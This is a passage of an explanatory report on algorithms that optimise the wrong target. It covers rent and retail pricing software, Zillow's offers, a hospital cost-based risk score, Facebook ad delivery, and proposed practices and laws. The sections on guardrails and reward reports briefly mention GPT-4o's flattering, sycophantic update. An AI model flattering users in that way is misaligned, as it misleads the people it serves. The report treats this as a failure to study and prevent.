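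Other defendants have accepted their own rules. In June 2026 the Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) set terms for the landlord LivCor. Its definition of sensitive information covers past, present and future signed rents, discounts, vacancies and lease expiry dates. It also covers data that reveal a property's prices only when combined with data from other properties, so a vendor could not avoid this definition by averaging the figures first.

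If the government's account is right, RealPage's software harmed tenants by doing what landlords paid for. More accurate demand forecasts would only have made it better at raising rents.

### Zillow Offers: bad forecasts or purchase targets

Zillow, an American property website, bought and resold homes through a business called Zillow Offers. On 2 November 2021 it announced that it was closing the business because it could not forecast home prices reliably. It wrote down the value of homes bought in the third quarter by $304 million and expected to lose another $240–265 million on fourth-quarter purchases, according to Hagens Berman, a law firm representing investors who sued.

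The investors give a different account, which a federal court summarised in *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). Zillow aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month but was falling behind its competitors by early 2021. An algorithm had generated its offers, with input from specialist pricing analysts. To catch up, managers allegedly started "Project Ketchup", which added systematic "overlays" to those offers. Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* describes the resulting offers as significantly above what the algorithm suggested.

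The forecast and the managers' override could both have contributed to Zillow's losses, and their effects can be calculated separately. Suppose the algorithm forecasts that a home will resell for $400,000 and that repairs and fees will cost $30,000. It recommends an offer of $365,000, for a profit of $5,000. Managers raise the offer by $10,000, and the home resells for $390,000. Zillow loses $15,000 instead of earning $5,000. Half of that $20,000 difference comes from the forecast error and half from the override.

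Doing this for the real purchases would require the algorithm's price, the final offer and the resale price of each home. Even then, the override might not be an error. Zillow allegedly missed its purchase targets in June 2021 because its algorithms were underestimating how fast prices were rising. If so, a higher offer could have been a reasonable correction. The override becomes a failure of the objective if managers set its size by how many homes they still needed to buy.

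Forecast errors also cost a buyer more than their average suggests, because owners choose which offers to accept. If half of a company's offers are $10,000 too high and half are $10,000 too low, the forecasts are right on average. But if 60% of owners accept the high offers and only 20% accept the low ones, the company overpays by an average of $5,000 on the homes it buys. A target for the number of purchases hides this overpayment, because overpriced purchases also count toward the target.

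By the investors' account, Zillow's objective was misspecified, because the company wanted profit and the number of homes bought was a poor proxy for it. Sellers benefited because Zillow paid more for their homes than the homes were worth to it. No court has yet decided whether this account is true. According to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, a judge has set the trial for September 2027.

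### Instacart's price tests

Instacart delivers groceries from other companies' shops. To find out whether it charged everyone the same, Consumer Reports, the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative and the media organisation More Perfect Union asked 437 shoppers in four cities to add the same items from the same shop to their baskets at the same time (Groundwork Collaborative, *Same Cart, Different Price*, 2025).

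At one Seattle store, a box of crackers cost some people $3.99 and others $4.89, a gap of 23%, according to 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025). The price differences came from experiments that used Eversight, Instacart's AI pricing software.

The program was meant to help retailers learn what prices customers would accept, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). If a shop pays $3 for the crackers, it earns $0.99 on a box at the lower price and $1.89 at the higher one, so the higher price is more profitable unless it drives away more than 48% of buyers. Instacart said the tests helped retailers keep prices affordable, according to KSL's *Instacart's AI technology is hiking prices as much as 20%*. But a test finds the price that is best for the shop, which is the lower price only if the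 higher one puts off enough shoppers.

Having everyone shop at the same time was a good design because it ruled out ordinary price changes over the day as an explanation for the gaps. But the results don't show how Instacart decided who saw which price, since gaps like these would appear whether it assigned shoppers to prices at random or estimated what each person was willing to pay.

The estimate of the yearly cost is less certain. *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows* (Lozo, 2025) reported that Instacart's price tests could cost shoppers an extra $1,200 a year. A household would lose the full gap between high and low prices only if it kept getting the high ones. If prices were assigned at random, it would get some of each, and its loss would depend on whether the tests raised average prices, which a comparison between shoppers can't show.

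The findings appeared on 9 December, and the reaction included an FTC investigation and a letter from Capitol Hill, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025). Instacart ended the program on 22 December. The company stopped offering retailers the technology to charge different shoppers different prices for the same groceries, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*.

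An experiment on the price of crackers can measure lost cracker sales, but not how customers react to learning about the experiment, because they normally don't find out. Instacart's tests may have been a good guide to profit until the report about them came out.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

Retailers that automatically match each other's prices can get stuck at a low price. Former Amazon employees, quoted by GeekWire, gave the example of a sale at Target, a rival chain. Amazon and other shops would match the sale price, and they would all stay at that price after the sale ended because each was still matching the others.

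Amazon spokesman Tim Doyle told Fortune (2023) that Project Nessie was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. He said that it ran for a few years on some products, did not work as intended, and had ended several years earlier.

The FTC lawsuit that accuses Amazon of filling its search results with irrelevant advertisements also accuses it of using a pricing algorithm, Nessie, to raise prices. According to Insurance Journal's *New FTC Court Filing* (2023), the complaint says that Amazon began testing in 2010 to see which retailers tracked its prices. Nessie then allegedly identified products on which other shops would follow a price increase, raised Amazon's price, and kept it high after they followed. The FTC puts the extra profit at more than $1 billion. It also says that Amazon called the project "an incredible success" and considered new experiments to improve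 it in 2020 and 2021, which suggests that the project had not failed.

Nessie could have both corrected prices that matching had pushed too low and raised prices above their usual level. Suppose an item normally costs $20 and every seller is stuck at $15 after a sale. Leading the price back to $20 would repair a fault in the matching rule, while leading it to $22 would use the rule to charge shoppers more. To tell which happened, a court would need to compare Nessie's prices with those from before the discount. Amazon's account describes a misspecified rule, because the company had told its software to match low prices without saying when to stop, whereas the FTC's account implies no fault in the objective from Amazon's point of view.

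Rivals with a simple price-matching rule were enough for Nessie to raise prices. They did not need to use a learning program, agree to anything or even know that Nessie existed.

### Pricing laws in 2026

New American laws mostly concern a different practice, which the FTC calls surveillance pricing. *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains that the term covers the use of detailed consumer data to help target prices or offers, although people in the debate don't all agree on a definition. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the practice in August.

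States and cities have moved faster than Congress. In June New York's legislature sent the governor a bill that would make the state the third to ban individual prices based on consumer data (Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*). By October Maryland had a ban in force and 24 states were considering more laws (The Business Index's *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices*, 2026). In November New York's city council voted overwhelmingly for a ban, the second by any city (Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*).

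A ban on using personal data would stop a shop from charging someone more because of their shopping history. It might not stop a price test that assigned customers at random, and it would not affect two petrol stations whose software has learned not to undercut each other, because that software needs no information about drivers. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that respond to a rival's price cut with a punishment designed to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues made a similar proposal for firms already under suspicion. An investigator can test how a program responds when a rival cuts its price, even though a human manager's decisions can't be rerun.

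## Audits of patient scores and ad delivery

Researchers have audited two other commercial systems closely enough to measure the effects of each system's objective: a score that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, and the software that decides which Facebook users see an advertisement. The patient score is the clearest measured case of a wrong target variable, because the researchers had its inputs, its label, its predictions and the patients' later health. For Facebook's advertisements, they had only the reports that any advertiser gets.

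### Ranking patients by cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who needs them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one widely used score.

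The study covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, white patients had an average of 3.8 active chronic conditions and Black patients had 4.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

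Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated closing the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the gap was, but a corrected score would probably raise the share by less, because the simulation swapped patients in only one direction and used illnesses from the year the score was meant to predict, which nobody could have known in advance.

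### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

The developer had trained the score to predict what each patient's care would cost in the coming year, without using race as an input. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, care cost on average $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients'. Less of the money went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on other obstacles to care, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and those patients' lower trust in the health system.

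Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for a white patient and $2,400 for a Black patient. With a cut-off of $12,000, white patients qualify with four conditions, while Black patients need five. This would happen even if the software predicted every bill exactly.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a label. This is true if the check compares cost with how much care people use. Comparing the scores with illness separately for Black and white patients, which is essentially what the audit did, would have revealed the problem.

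### Retraining on a different label

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. They tested each model on the third of patients they had kept out of training. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
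|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The middle row, for the model trained on avoidable cost, matters for a hospital that mainly wants to save money. These programmes save money by preventing emergencies, but they raise spending on things like primary care. The avoidable-cost model found more of the spending that a programme could prevent, so total cost was a poor label even for a hospital with no interest in fairness.

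A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy. It may miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. It also does not measure how much a patient would gain from the programme, though hospitals assume that the sickest patients gain most.

Doctors had a say in who enrolled, so they could have corrected the score, but they changed little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

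### Who chose the label, and who repaired it

The developer chose to predict cost, which insurers' records already contained, much as the data scientists in the interview studies chose labels they already had. Its competitors also chose cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used models, including this one, it graded them on how well they predicted cost. A hospital that relied on the comparison would have learned which model predicted cost best, but not whether cost was the right thing to predict.

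The hospital bought the score and used it to decide who got help. Patients had no part in either decision, and those who missed out on help because of their scores had little chance of finding out.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, which they do not name, only after finishing their analysis. The developer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the model and its inputs but replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The change cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

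The repair was still a trial when the paper came out in October 2019. The researchers were working with the developer, unpaid, on better measures of health for a future version. The result is encouraging because the repair needed no new statistical technique. It shows what a developer could do after outsiders had found the fault, but not how many developers did it.

Later papers have used the case to develop checks that can be run earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that compares possible labels for different groups of patients. It could identify the least biased of the three labels in the table from a sample of only 1,024 patients. A company could therefore run such a check before building a full model, if its data included a better label to compare.

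The choice of inputs also matters, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* reanalyses the 2019 case to study it. An input can improve a prediction of cost by revealing who has poor access to care. For example, living far from a specialist may lower a patient's bills without making the patient any healthier, so adding distance to the model could make it better at predicting cost but worse at ranking need. However, the reanalysis cannot show how many hospitals still rank patients by cost.

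### How Facebook chooses who sees a job advertisement

An advertiser on Facebook decides who is eligible to see an advertisement, and Facebook decides which of those people actually see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's auction uses to compare advertisements:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality

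The action rate is the predicted probability that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer bids $2 a click to advertise a job in the lumber industry, and the quality term adds $0.01. If the model predicts a 2% chance of a click from men and 1% from women, the advertisement is worth $0.05 when the user is a man and $0.03 when the user is a woman. Against a rival advertisement worth $0.04, it wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. In practice, rivals' values vary, so audiences are less skewed, but the auction can still turn a modest difference in predicted clicks into a large difference in who sees the advertisement.

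Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this by spending more than $8,500 on their own advertisements. In one experiment they advertised 11 kinds of job, with five different images for each. They ran all the advertisements at the same time for 24 hours, with the same budget and eligible audience, and instructed Facebook to get clicks. The advertisements faced the same competition, so differences in who saw them had to come from how Facebook treated their content.

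Facebook tells advertisers the gender and location of the people they reach, but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race. They made an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so that they could tell a viewer's race from the viewer's location. They had to exclude the roughly 10% of views that came from outside these areas.

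In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Audiences for housing ads varied less, from about 51% Black for cheap houses for sale to 73% for luxury rentals, so Facebook was not simply showing expensive homes to white users.

To help explain the skew, Ali and colleagues made images 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square while the image data remained in the file. Advertisements with stereotypically male images still reached more men than those with stereotypically female ones. Users couldn't see the pictures, so Facebook's software must have classified them automatically.

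Budget also affected who saw an ad. With identical content, audiences were over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high budgets, probably because other advertisers bid more for women. An employer with little money could therefore miss women without intending to, even if the click prediction were removed.

The test shows that Facebook could deliver an advertisement to a skewed audience even when its targeting was neutral. It does not show the average skew across all job advertisements, because the researchers wrote the ones they tested. They also chose clicks as the goal, a choice Facebook leaves to the advertiser. Clicks may suit an employer who just wants applicants, but the harm falls on people who never see the vacancy.

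### The housing settlement

On 21 June 2022 the American government sued Meta over housing advertisements and announced a settlement the same day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* calls the lawsuit the department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. It also agreed to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and to build a system to reduce skew by sex and race.

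The new Variance Reduction System compares the people who see a housing advertisement with those who were eligible to see it. For each advertisement it calculates

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

where the sum runs over the groups. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and the actual audience is 40% men and 60% women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the shares closer together. It does not receive the race or sex of individual users when it adjusts a bid. As *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes, the result is no different from using them directly if the system achieves its goal.

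In January 2023, the government and Meta agreed that variance would be at most 10% by sex for 91.7% of housing advertisements and by estimated race for 81.0%, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026. Meta also volunteered to apply the system to job and credit advertisements. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought cases against the company, told ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will" rather than feasibility.

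### Whether the repair worked

Imana and colleagues tested the new system with 36 pairs of advertisements, each with a budget of $20. The two advertisements in a pair were identical, except that the researchers labelled one as housing, which switched the system on. They advertised hair care, golf and similar products rather than housing, because Facebook may reject a real housing advertisement that lacks the label.

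| Measure | System off | System on |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by race | Above 10% in all 18 tests | Below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 |
| Variance by sex | Below 5% in 15 of 18 tests | Slightly lower in some |
| People reached | Baseline | 9.8% fewer |
| Cost of reaching 1,000 people | Baseline | 12.0% higher |

The last two rows largely describe the same loss, since a fixed budget that reaches fewer people costs more per person. The first row relies on an estimate of Meta's benchmark, which Imana and colleagues could not see. They estimated it by averaging the audiences they got with the system on. Their result shows that the system gave very different advertisements similar audiences, but not that those audiences matched the one Meta was supposed to aim for.

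The voluntary part, which covered job and credit ads, worked much less well. Meta had no legal targets to meet for those categories. The audience for one hair-care ad was normally 60–65% Black. That share fell to 43–44% when the ad carried the housing label, but only to 55–60% with a job or credit label. This comparison used one product and three audiences, so it is weaker evidence than the main test.

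The repair also introduced a new proxy. The government wanted more people to have a fair chance of hearing about housing, but the settlement's measure was the variance in impressions, the number of times people saw an advertisement. If 100 men each see it once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero. A company can also lower the variance by showing the advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing it to more people in the other group. In four of six tests with the hair-care advertisement, both of the compared groups saw it less.

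Another gap is that the targets count advertisements rather than viewers. Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 political advertisements and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though the researchers had no evidence that it did so.

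Other designs might avoid some of these costs. Imana and colleagues tried splitting the advertiser's budget between groups, and reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends asking users which housing, job and credit advertisements they want, instead of relying on the platform's judgement of relevance. That would change the objective, whereas Meta's system keeps the old objective and corrects its results.

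### What an auditor has to see

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the fault to the label because they had individual scores and a separate record of each patient's health. A hospital that buys a score has both, so it can repeat their main comparison without the developer's permission. The comparison doesn't show whether the programme helps the people it selects. The hospital must also use outcome data that is separate from the label, since checking the scores against costs, the label in this case, would have found almost nothing wrong.

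Researchers can buy test advertisements without the platform's cooperation. They can change an advertisement's content and see how its audience changes, but they have to infer why, because they can't see the predicted click rates or the rival bids. The tests also don't show whom real employers failed to reach.

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the settlement's official reviewer, subject to the government's consent, and paid the firm. Every four months, Meta sent it totals for each housing advertisement. Unlike outsiders, Guidehouse could check Meta's arithmetic on real advertisements. But it ran no test advertisements, could do little to verify the totals, and received no information about costs. Imana and colleagues recommend adding test advertisements to such reviews, and their own 36 pairs of advertisements had a total budget of $1,440.

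## Practices and rules meant to prevent a wrong objective

The developer of the patient score could have found its fault before selling it, because the check needed only health records that hospitals already kept. A better check would have made little difference at Facebook, where data scientists found the side effects of the MSI metric and wrote memos about them but had no authority to change the formula. A practice meant to prevent a wrong objective therefore has to reveal the fault or give somebody the power to act on it, and few of the usual practices do both.

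| Practice | Failure it might have caught | Evidence that it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement of the target and who approved it | CarCorp's drift from better leads to a credit score | Worked examples only | Staff time, and a risk of empty paperwork |
| Comparison of several labels | Cost as a stand-in for patients' needs | Strong, from retrained models and a live shop test | Needs a better record to compare with |
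| Guardrail whose owner can block a launch | GPT-4o's flattery | Companies' own accounts | Blocks some harmless changes |
| Long-term holdout | Dropping Facebook's clickbait penalties | A few published reversals | Delayed gains and old code to maintain |
| User surveys and quality signals | YouTube's early reliance on clicks | Mixed | Few people answer, and engagement may dip |
| Review after launch | Points for angry reactions | One clear case at Facebook | Disturbs metrics that other teams rely on |
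| Published metrics | X's heavy weight on replies | Outsiders can check the arithmetic | People tailor posts to the formula |

### Writing down what the target stands for

A useful statement can fit on half a page. CarCorp's might have named the goal (leads that dealers want to keep buying), the target (a credit score above 500), the reason for thinking the target tracks the goal (market research and word of mouth) and the manager who accepted that reason. The drift from the original goal to the final target is obvious only to someone who reads the two side by side.

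The most detailed template is the reward report. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed it as a companion to two existing kinds of document, datasheets for data and model cards for trained models, since neither is about what a system optimises. In that version, designers would write the report before deployment. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, made it a document that the company keeps updating, because a system in use changes its surroundings. They mention navigation software that sent drivers down a short cut through the Californian town of Los Gatos and jammed its suburban roads. The template has six parts:

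- system details, including who runs the system and the dates when the reward is in force;
- optimisation intent, which gives the goal in words, the metrics inside the reward, the metrics left out of it, and known ways of gaming it;
- institutional interface, meaning whose interests the system affects and how they can contest a decision;
- implementation, including how the designers measured each part of the reward and chose its scale;
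- evaluation, with the tests so far and the standards the system has to meet;
- maintenance, with the date of the next review, events that would bring it forward, and a log of changes.

The entry for "oversight metrics" is probably the most valuable. In it, designers list anything they monitor but do not reward, and explain why they do not reward it. If OpenAI had filled in this entry for the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, it would have had to list sycophancy or leave out a behaviour that its own published principles discouraged, and someone might have noticed the omission.

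Gilbert and colleagues worked with Meta's designers on a report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and meant to improve through users' feedback. The exercise raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation. The paper also has examples for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. The examples show that the template is usable, but Gilbert and colleagues did not test whether teams that use it choose better objectives than teams that don't.

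Facebook's experience is a reason to doubt that templates will prevent a wrong objective. Its staff described the failures of the MSI metric in more detail than most templates would require. In 2019 they confirmed that angry reactions were a problem, but those reactions still earned points until September 2020. It is useful to ask who holds a veto, but completing a form doesn't give anyone that power.

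### Comparing labels before building the model

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, two of the researchers who audited the patient score, later helped write the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide from Chicago Booth's Center for Applied AI for organisations that want to check their own algorithms. Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay* lists the guide's four steps. An organisation makes an inventory of the algorithms it uses, screens them for bias, retrains or suspends the biased ones, and sets up structures to prevent bias from returning.

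The inventory is needed because a hospital can't question the label of a score it has forgotten it bought. In the screening step, before anyone opens the data, the team has to say what information an ideal algorithm would provide. The playbook calls this the ideal target. For a programme of extra care, it might be how much each patient would benefit. The team then looks for a recorded outcome to stand in for it. Many of the data scientists in the interview studies started instead from the outcomes they had.

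To screen the label, the team needs a second measure that is closer to the ideal target. The team sorts people into bands by score and checks whether those in the same band have similar results on the second measure, regardless of group. The 2019 audit exposed the use of cost this way. Digitec Galaxus made a related comparison when it trained one model on clicks and another on orders. Comparing labels is the best supported practice in the table, with evidence from these two cases and from Guo and colleagues' experiment on students.

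A screen for bias compares groups, so a label that is equally bad for everybody can pass. If the patient score had understated everyone's needs by the same proportion, Black and white patients with the same score would have been equally ill, but the programme might still have picked people it could not help. A team should therefore also check how well each label identifies the right people overall, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared shares of avoidable costs.

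The comparison is easy when a better record exists. CarCorp needed dealers' decisions on loans, but the dealers gained little by sharing them. The playbook grew out of work with health-care organisations, which keep unusually rich records of outcomes. Its authors write that they have applied the same lessons in financial technology and criminal justice, where a second measure may be harder to find.

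### Guardrails with an owner

Most large companies already have guardrail metrics, but someone needs the authority to stop a launch when one crosses its limit. At Facebook in April 2020, Mark Zuckerberg protected the MSI metric, while the team responsible for the misinformation metrics could only propose changes. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o, but the company went ahead with the launch. It has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch.

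Such a promise means little unless the guardrail's owner is outside the team whose KPI the launch would improve. The owner and the team should agree on the limit before the test, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a fall was small. An executive may still overrule the owner, but should have to sign the decision and give a reason. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests this division of labour, in which one person is rewarded for the measurable gain and another is responsible for what it might displace.

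Many guardrails block a change only if it lowers the metric by a statistically significant amount. A fall of 0.1% will often go undetected, and fifty launches that each cause one will lower the metric by about 5%. A stricter rule requires the team to show that any fall is smaller than an agreed limit, but this needs larger experiments.

Adding guardrails makes false alarms more likely. If a harmless change has a 2.5% chance of tripping each of 20 unrelated guardrails, it has about a 40% chance of tripping at least one. A company that blocked every such change would lose a lot of good work, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. It would do better with a few guardrails whose owners can order a second test before blocking a change.

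Nearly all the evidence comes from companies' own accounts, which can't show how often a veto prevents harm. According to testimony about Instagram's break reminder, managers blocked the safety feature because they feared having to explain a fall in the core metrics. A guardrail owner whose bonus depends on those metrics would face the same pressure.

### Holdouts, surveys and reviews

Holdouts cost less than people often assume, at least for a large company. Suppose a shop with $10 billion in yearly revenue withholds a year's changes from 1% of its customers, and those changes raise revenue by 3%. The holdout costs the shop $3 million, or 0.03% of revenue. Engineers also have to keep the old version working for a year, which may be a bigger burden than the lost sales.

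A holdout is less useful to a small company. If the company has 100,000 subscribers, a 1% holdout contains 1,000 people. If 60% of them are still paying after a year, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the company could miss a serious loss. To detect it reliably, the company would need a much bigger holdout, which would delay real improvements for many more customers.

Surveys and quality signals can capture some of what engagement leaves out, but they work better as additions to engagement than as replacements for it. Jonathan Stray told Hendrix that people "genuinely do spend more of our time on things that matter to us", and that ranking by engagement often makes a better product. It is hard to decide how much weight to give a survey prediction when only a small, unusual group of users has answered. The survey has little effect if the weight is too low, but too high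 a weight lets the errors of a weak model shape the feed.

A review after launch needs a date and a trigger. Gilbert and colleagues suggest triggering one when a metric leaves its safe range or when a defined group with the power to demand an audit does so. Either trigger could have helped at Facebook. If the company had required a decision within three months of any finding that a weight was spreading misinformation, it would have had to deal with the angry face's weight in 2019 or early 2020 instead of September 2020. By its own later measurements, it would have lost no activity.

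Publishing the formula lets outsiders do some of this reviewing. When X published its weights, outsiders could work out how much less a reply now counts, but people could also see which reactions to seek. A company worried about this could publish results instead, such as the share of users who said a visit was worth their time. Results are harder to game than weights, but outsiders can't check them without access to the survey.

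### The "Better Feeds" proposal

*Better Feeds*, a guide for policymakers and product designers published in March 2025, is the most developed proposal for feeds and combines several of these practices. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which connects independent research with technology policy and design, brought together researchers and people from industry to write it. Marchionini calls the team impressive in *Recommender Systems Should Drive Feeds That Consider Long-term Value to People*. The guide's six sections include an introduction to recommender systems for lay readers and an explanation of the research on how and why platforms tune them as they do.

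The aim is "long-term user value", which Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) defines as outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". The brief accepts that engagement suits platforms that depend on advertising, but links it to risks such as the spread of illegal content and overuse by minors.

The guide recommends that platforms disclose the data and weights behind their rankings, along with the metrics they use for long-term value. It also recommends that they give users a real choice of feeds, with minors getting one designed for long-term value by default, and that they run long-term holdouts and report the results. Together, these measures would have exposed much of what the public learned about Facebook only from leaks, including the weights in the MSI metric and the results of the integrity holdout.

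Long-term user value is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues' "considered self" wants. It is a better goal than retention, since people may return for years to a feed that is barely worth their time. But a platform can't record this value directly and would have to estimate it from surveys, retention or users' settings. A ranking system could over-optimize any of these proxies. If the company disclosed which proxy it used, outsiders could at least argue about the choice.

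The definition also counts only the people who use the feed. In Milli and colleagues' audit, a feed built from users' stated preferences still contained many attacks on the other political side, because readers didn't mind them. Someone who thinks carefully about the future may sincerely want a feed full of insults aimed at other people. To deal with that, a platform has to add a guardrail or another term in the objective, and defend it to users who didn't ask for it.

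The Knight-Georgetown Institute has since published a commentary on six trends in the design of recommender systems, which it takes as proof that better feeds are possible. That may well be true, but examples picked by the proposal's supporters can't show whether a large platform would keep such a feed after a bad quarter.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making companies write down their objectives. For each "high-risk" system, the provider must prepare technical documentation. Annex IV lists the required contents, including the system's intended purpose, the main design choices and their rationale, and "what the system is designed to optimise for".

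Suppose the vendor of the patient score had completed this documentation. It would have stated that the system's intended purpose was to find patients who need extra care, and that the system optimised the accuracy of predicted costs. Both statements would have been true and the document complete. An official who read them together might have asked why a hospital should assume that costs reflect needs. But the Act does not require the purpose and the optimisation target to match, and companies show the documentation only to authorities, not to the public, so the safeguard depends on an official noticing the mismatch.

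The duty does not yet apply. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

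| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | Employment, education, access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that EU safety law already covers | Some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms the 2027 date. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so an old objective could remain undocumented for even longer.

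The list of high-risk uses also leaves out much of what has gone wrong. It covers software for judging people's creditworthiness, which would probably include a model like CarCorp's, and software for targeting job advertisements, but not ordinary social media feeds, shop rankings or the pricing of groceries and rents. This part of the Act would therefore not require a company to record that it was maximising comments, sessions or the rent of a whole city.

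Feeds come under another law, the Digital Services Act. Platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more than others. They don't have to publish weights, so "we show you posts you may find interesting, based on your activity" may be most of what is required. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Every year they must assess "systemic risks", which include harm to minors and to public debate, reduce the ones they find, and pay for an independent audit. The law lists changing the recommender system as one way to reduce a risk.

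This last duty could apply to the objective itself, although enforcement has mostly started with other matters. The European Commission's first fine under the law, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, an archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It suggested that TikTok would need to change its basic design. TikTok can contest the finding, but it is a sign that regulators may treat what a feed maximises as a risk in itself, rather than only requiring companies to describe it.

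### American feed laws and free speech

American states have mostly regulated how feeds use information about their users. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Both laws roughly define such a feed as one that selects or orders posts using information about the user or the user's device.

This definition ignores the feed's objective and relies on personalisation as a proxy. A feed that used a teenager's survey answers to find videos they would later be glad to have watched could count as addictive, while one that showed every teenager in the state the same compulsive videos might not. The legislators had a reason to choose this proxy, because a court can establish whether a company uses personal data more easily than whether a feed serves a child's interests. Personalisation also helps make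 engagement ranking effective.

The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a 2021 US Senate bill, would have required platforms to offer a version of their feed that doesn't use user-specific data. *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, a paper from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, objects that the bill would also have covered hiking apps and news sites, and forced many services to offer a useless version of themselves.

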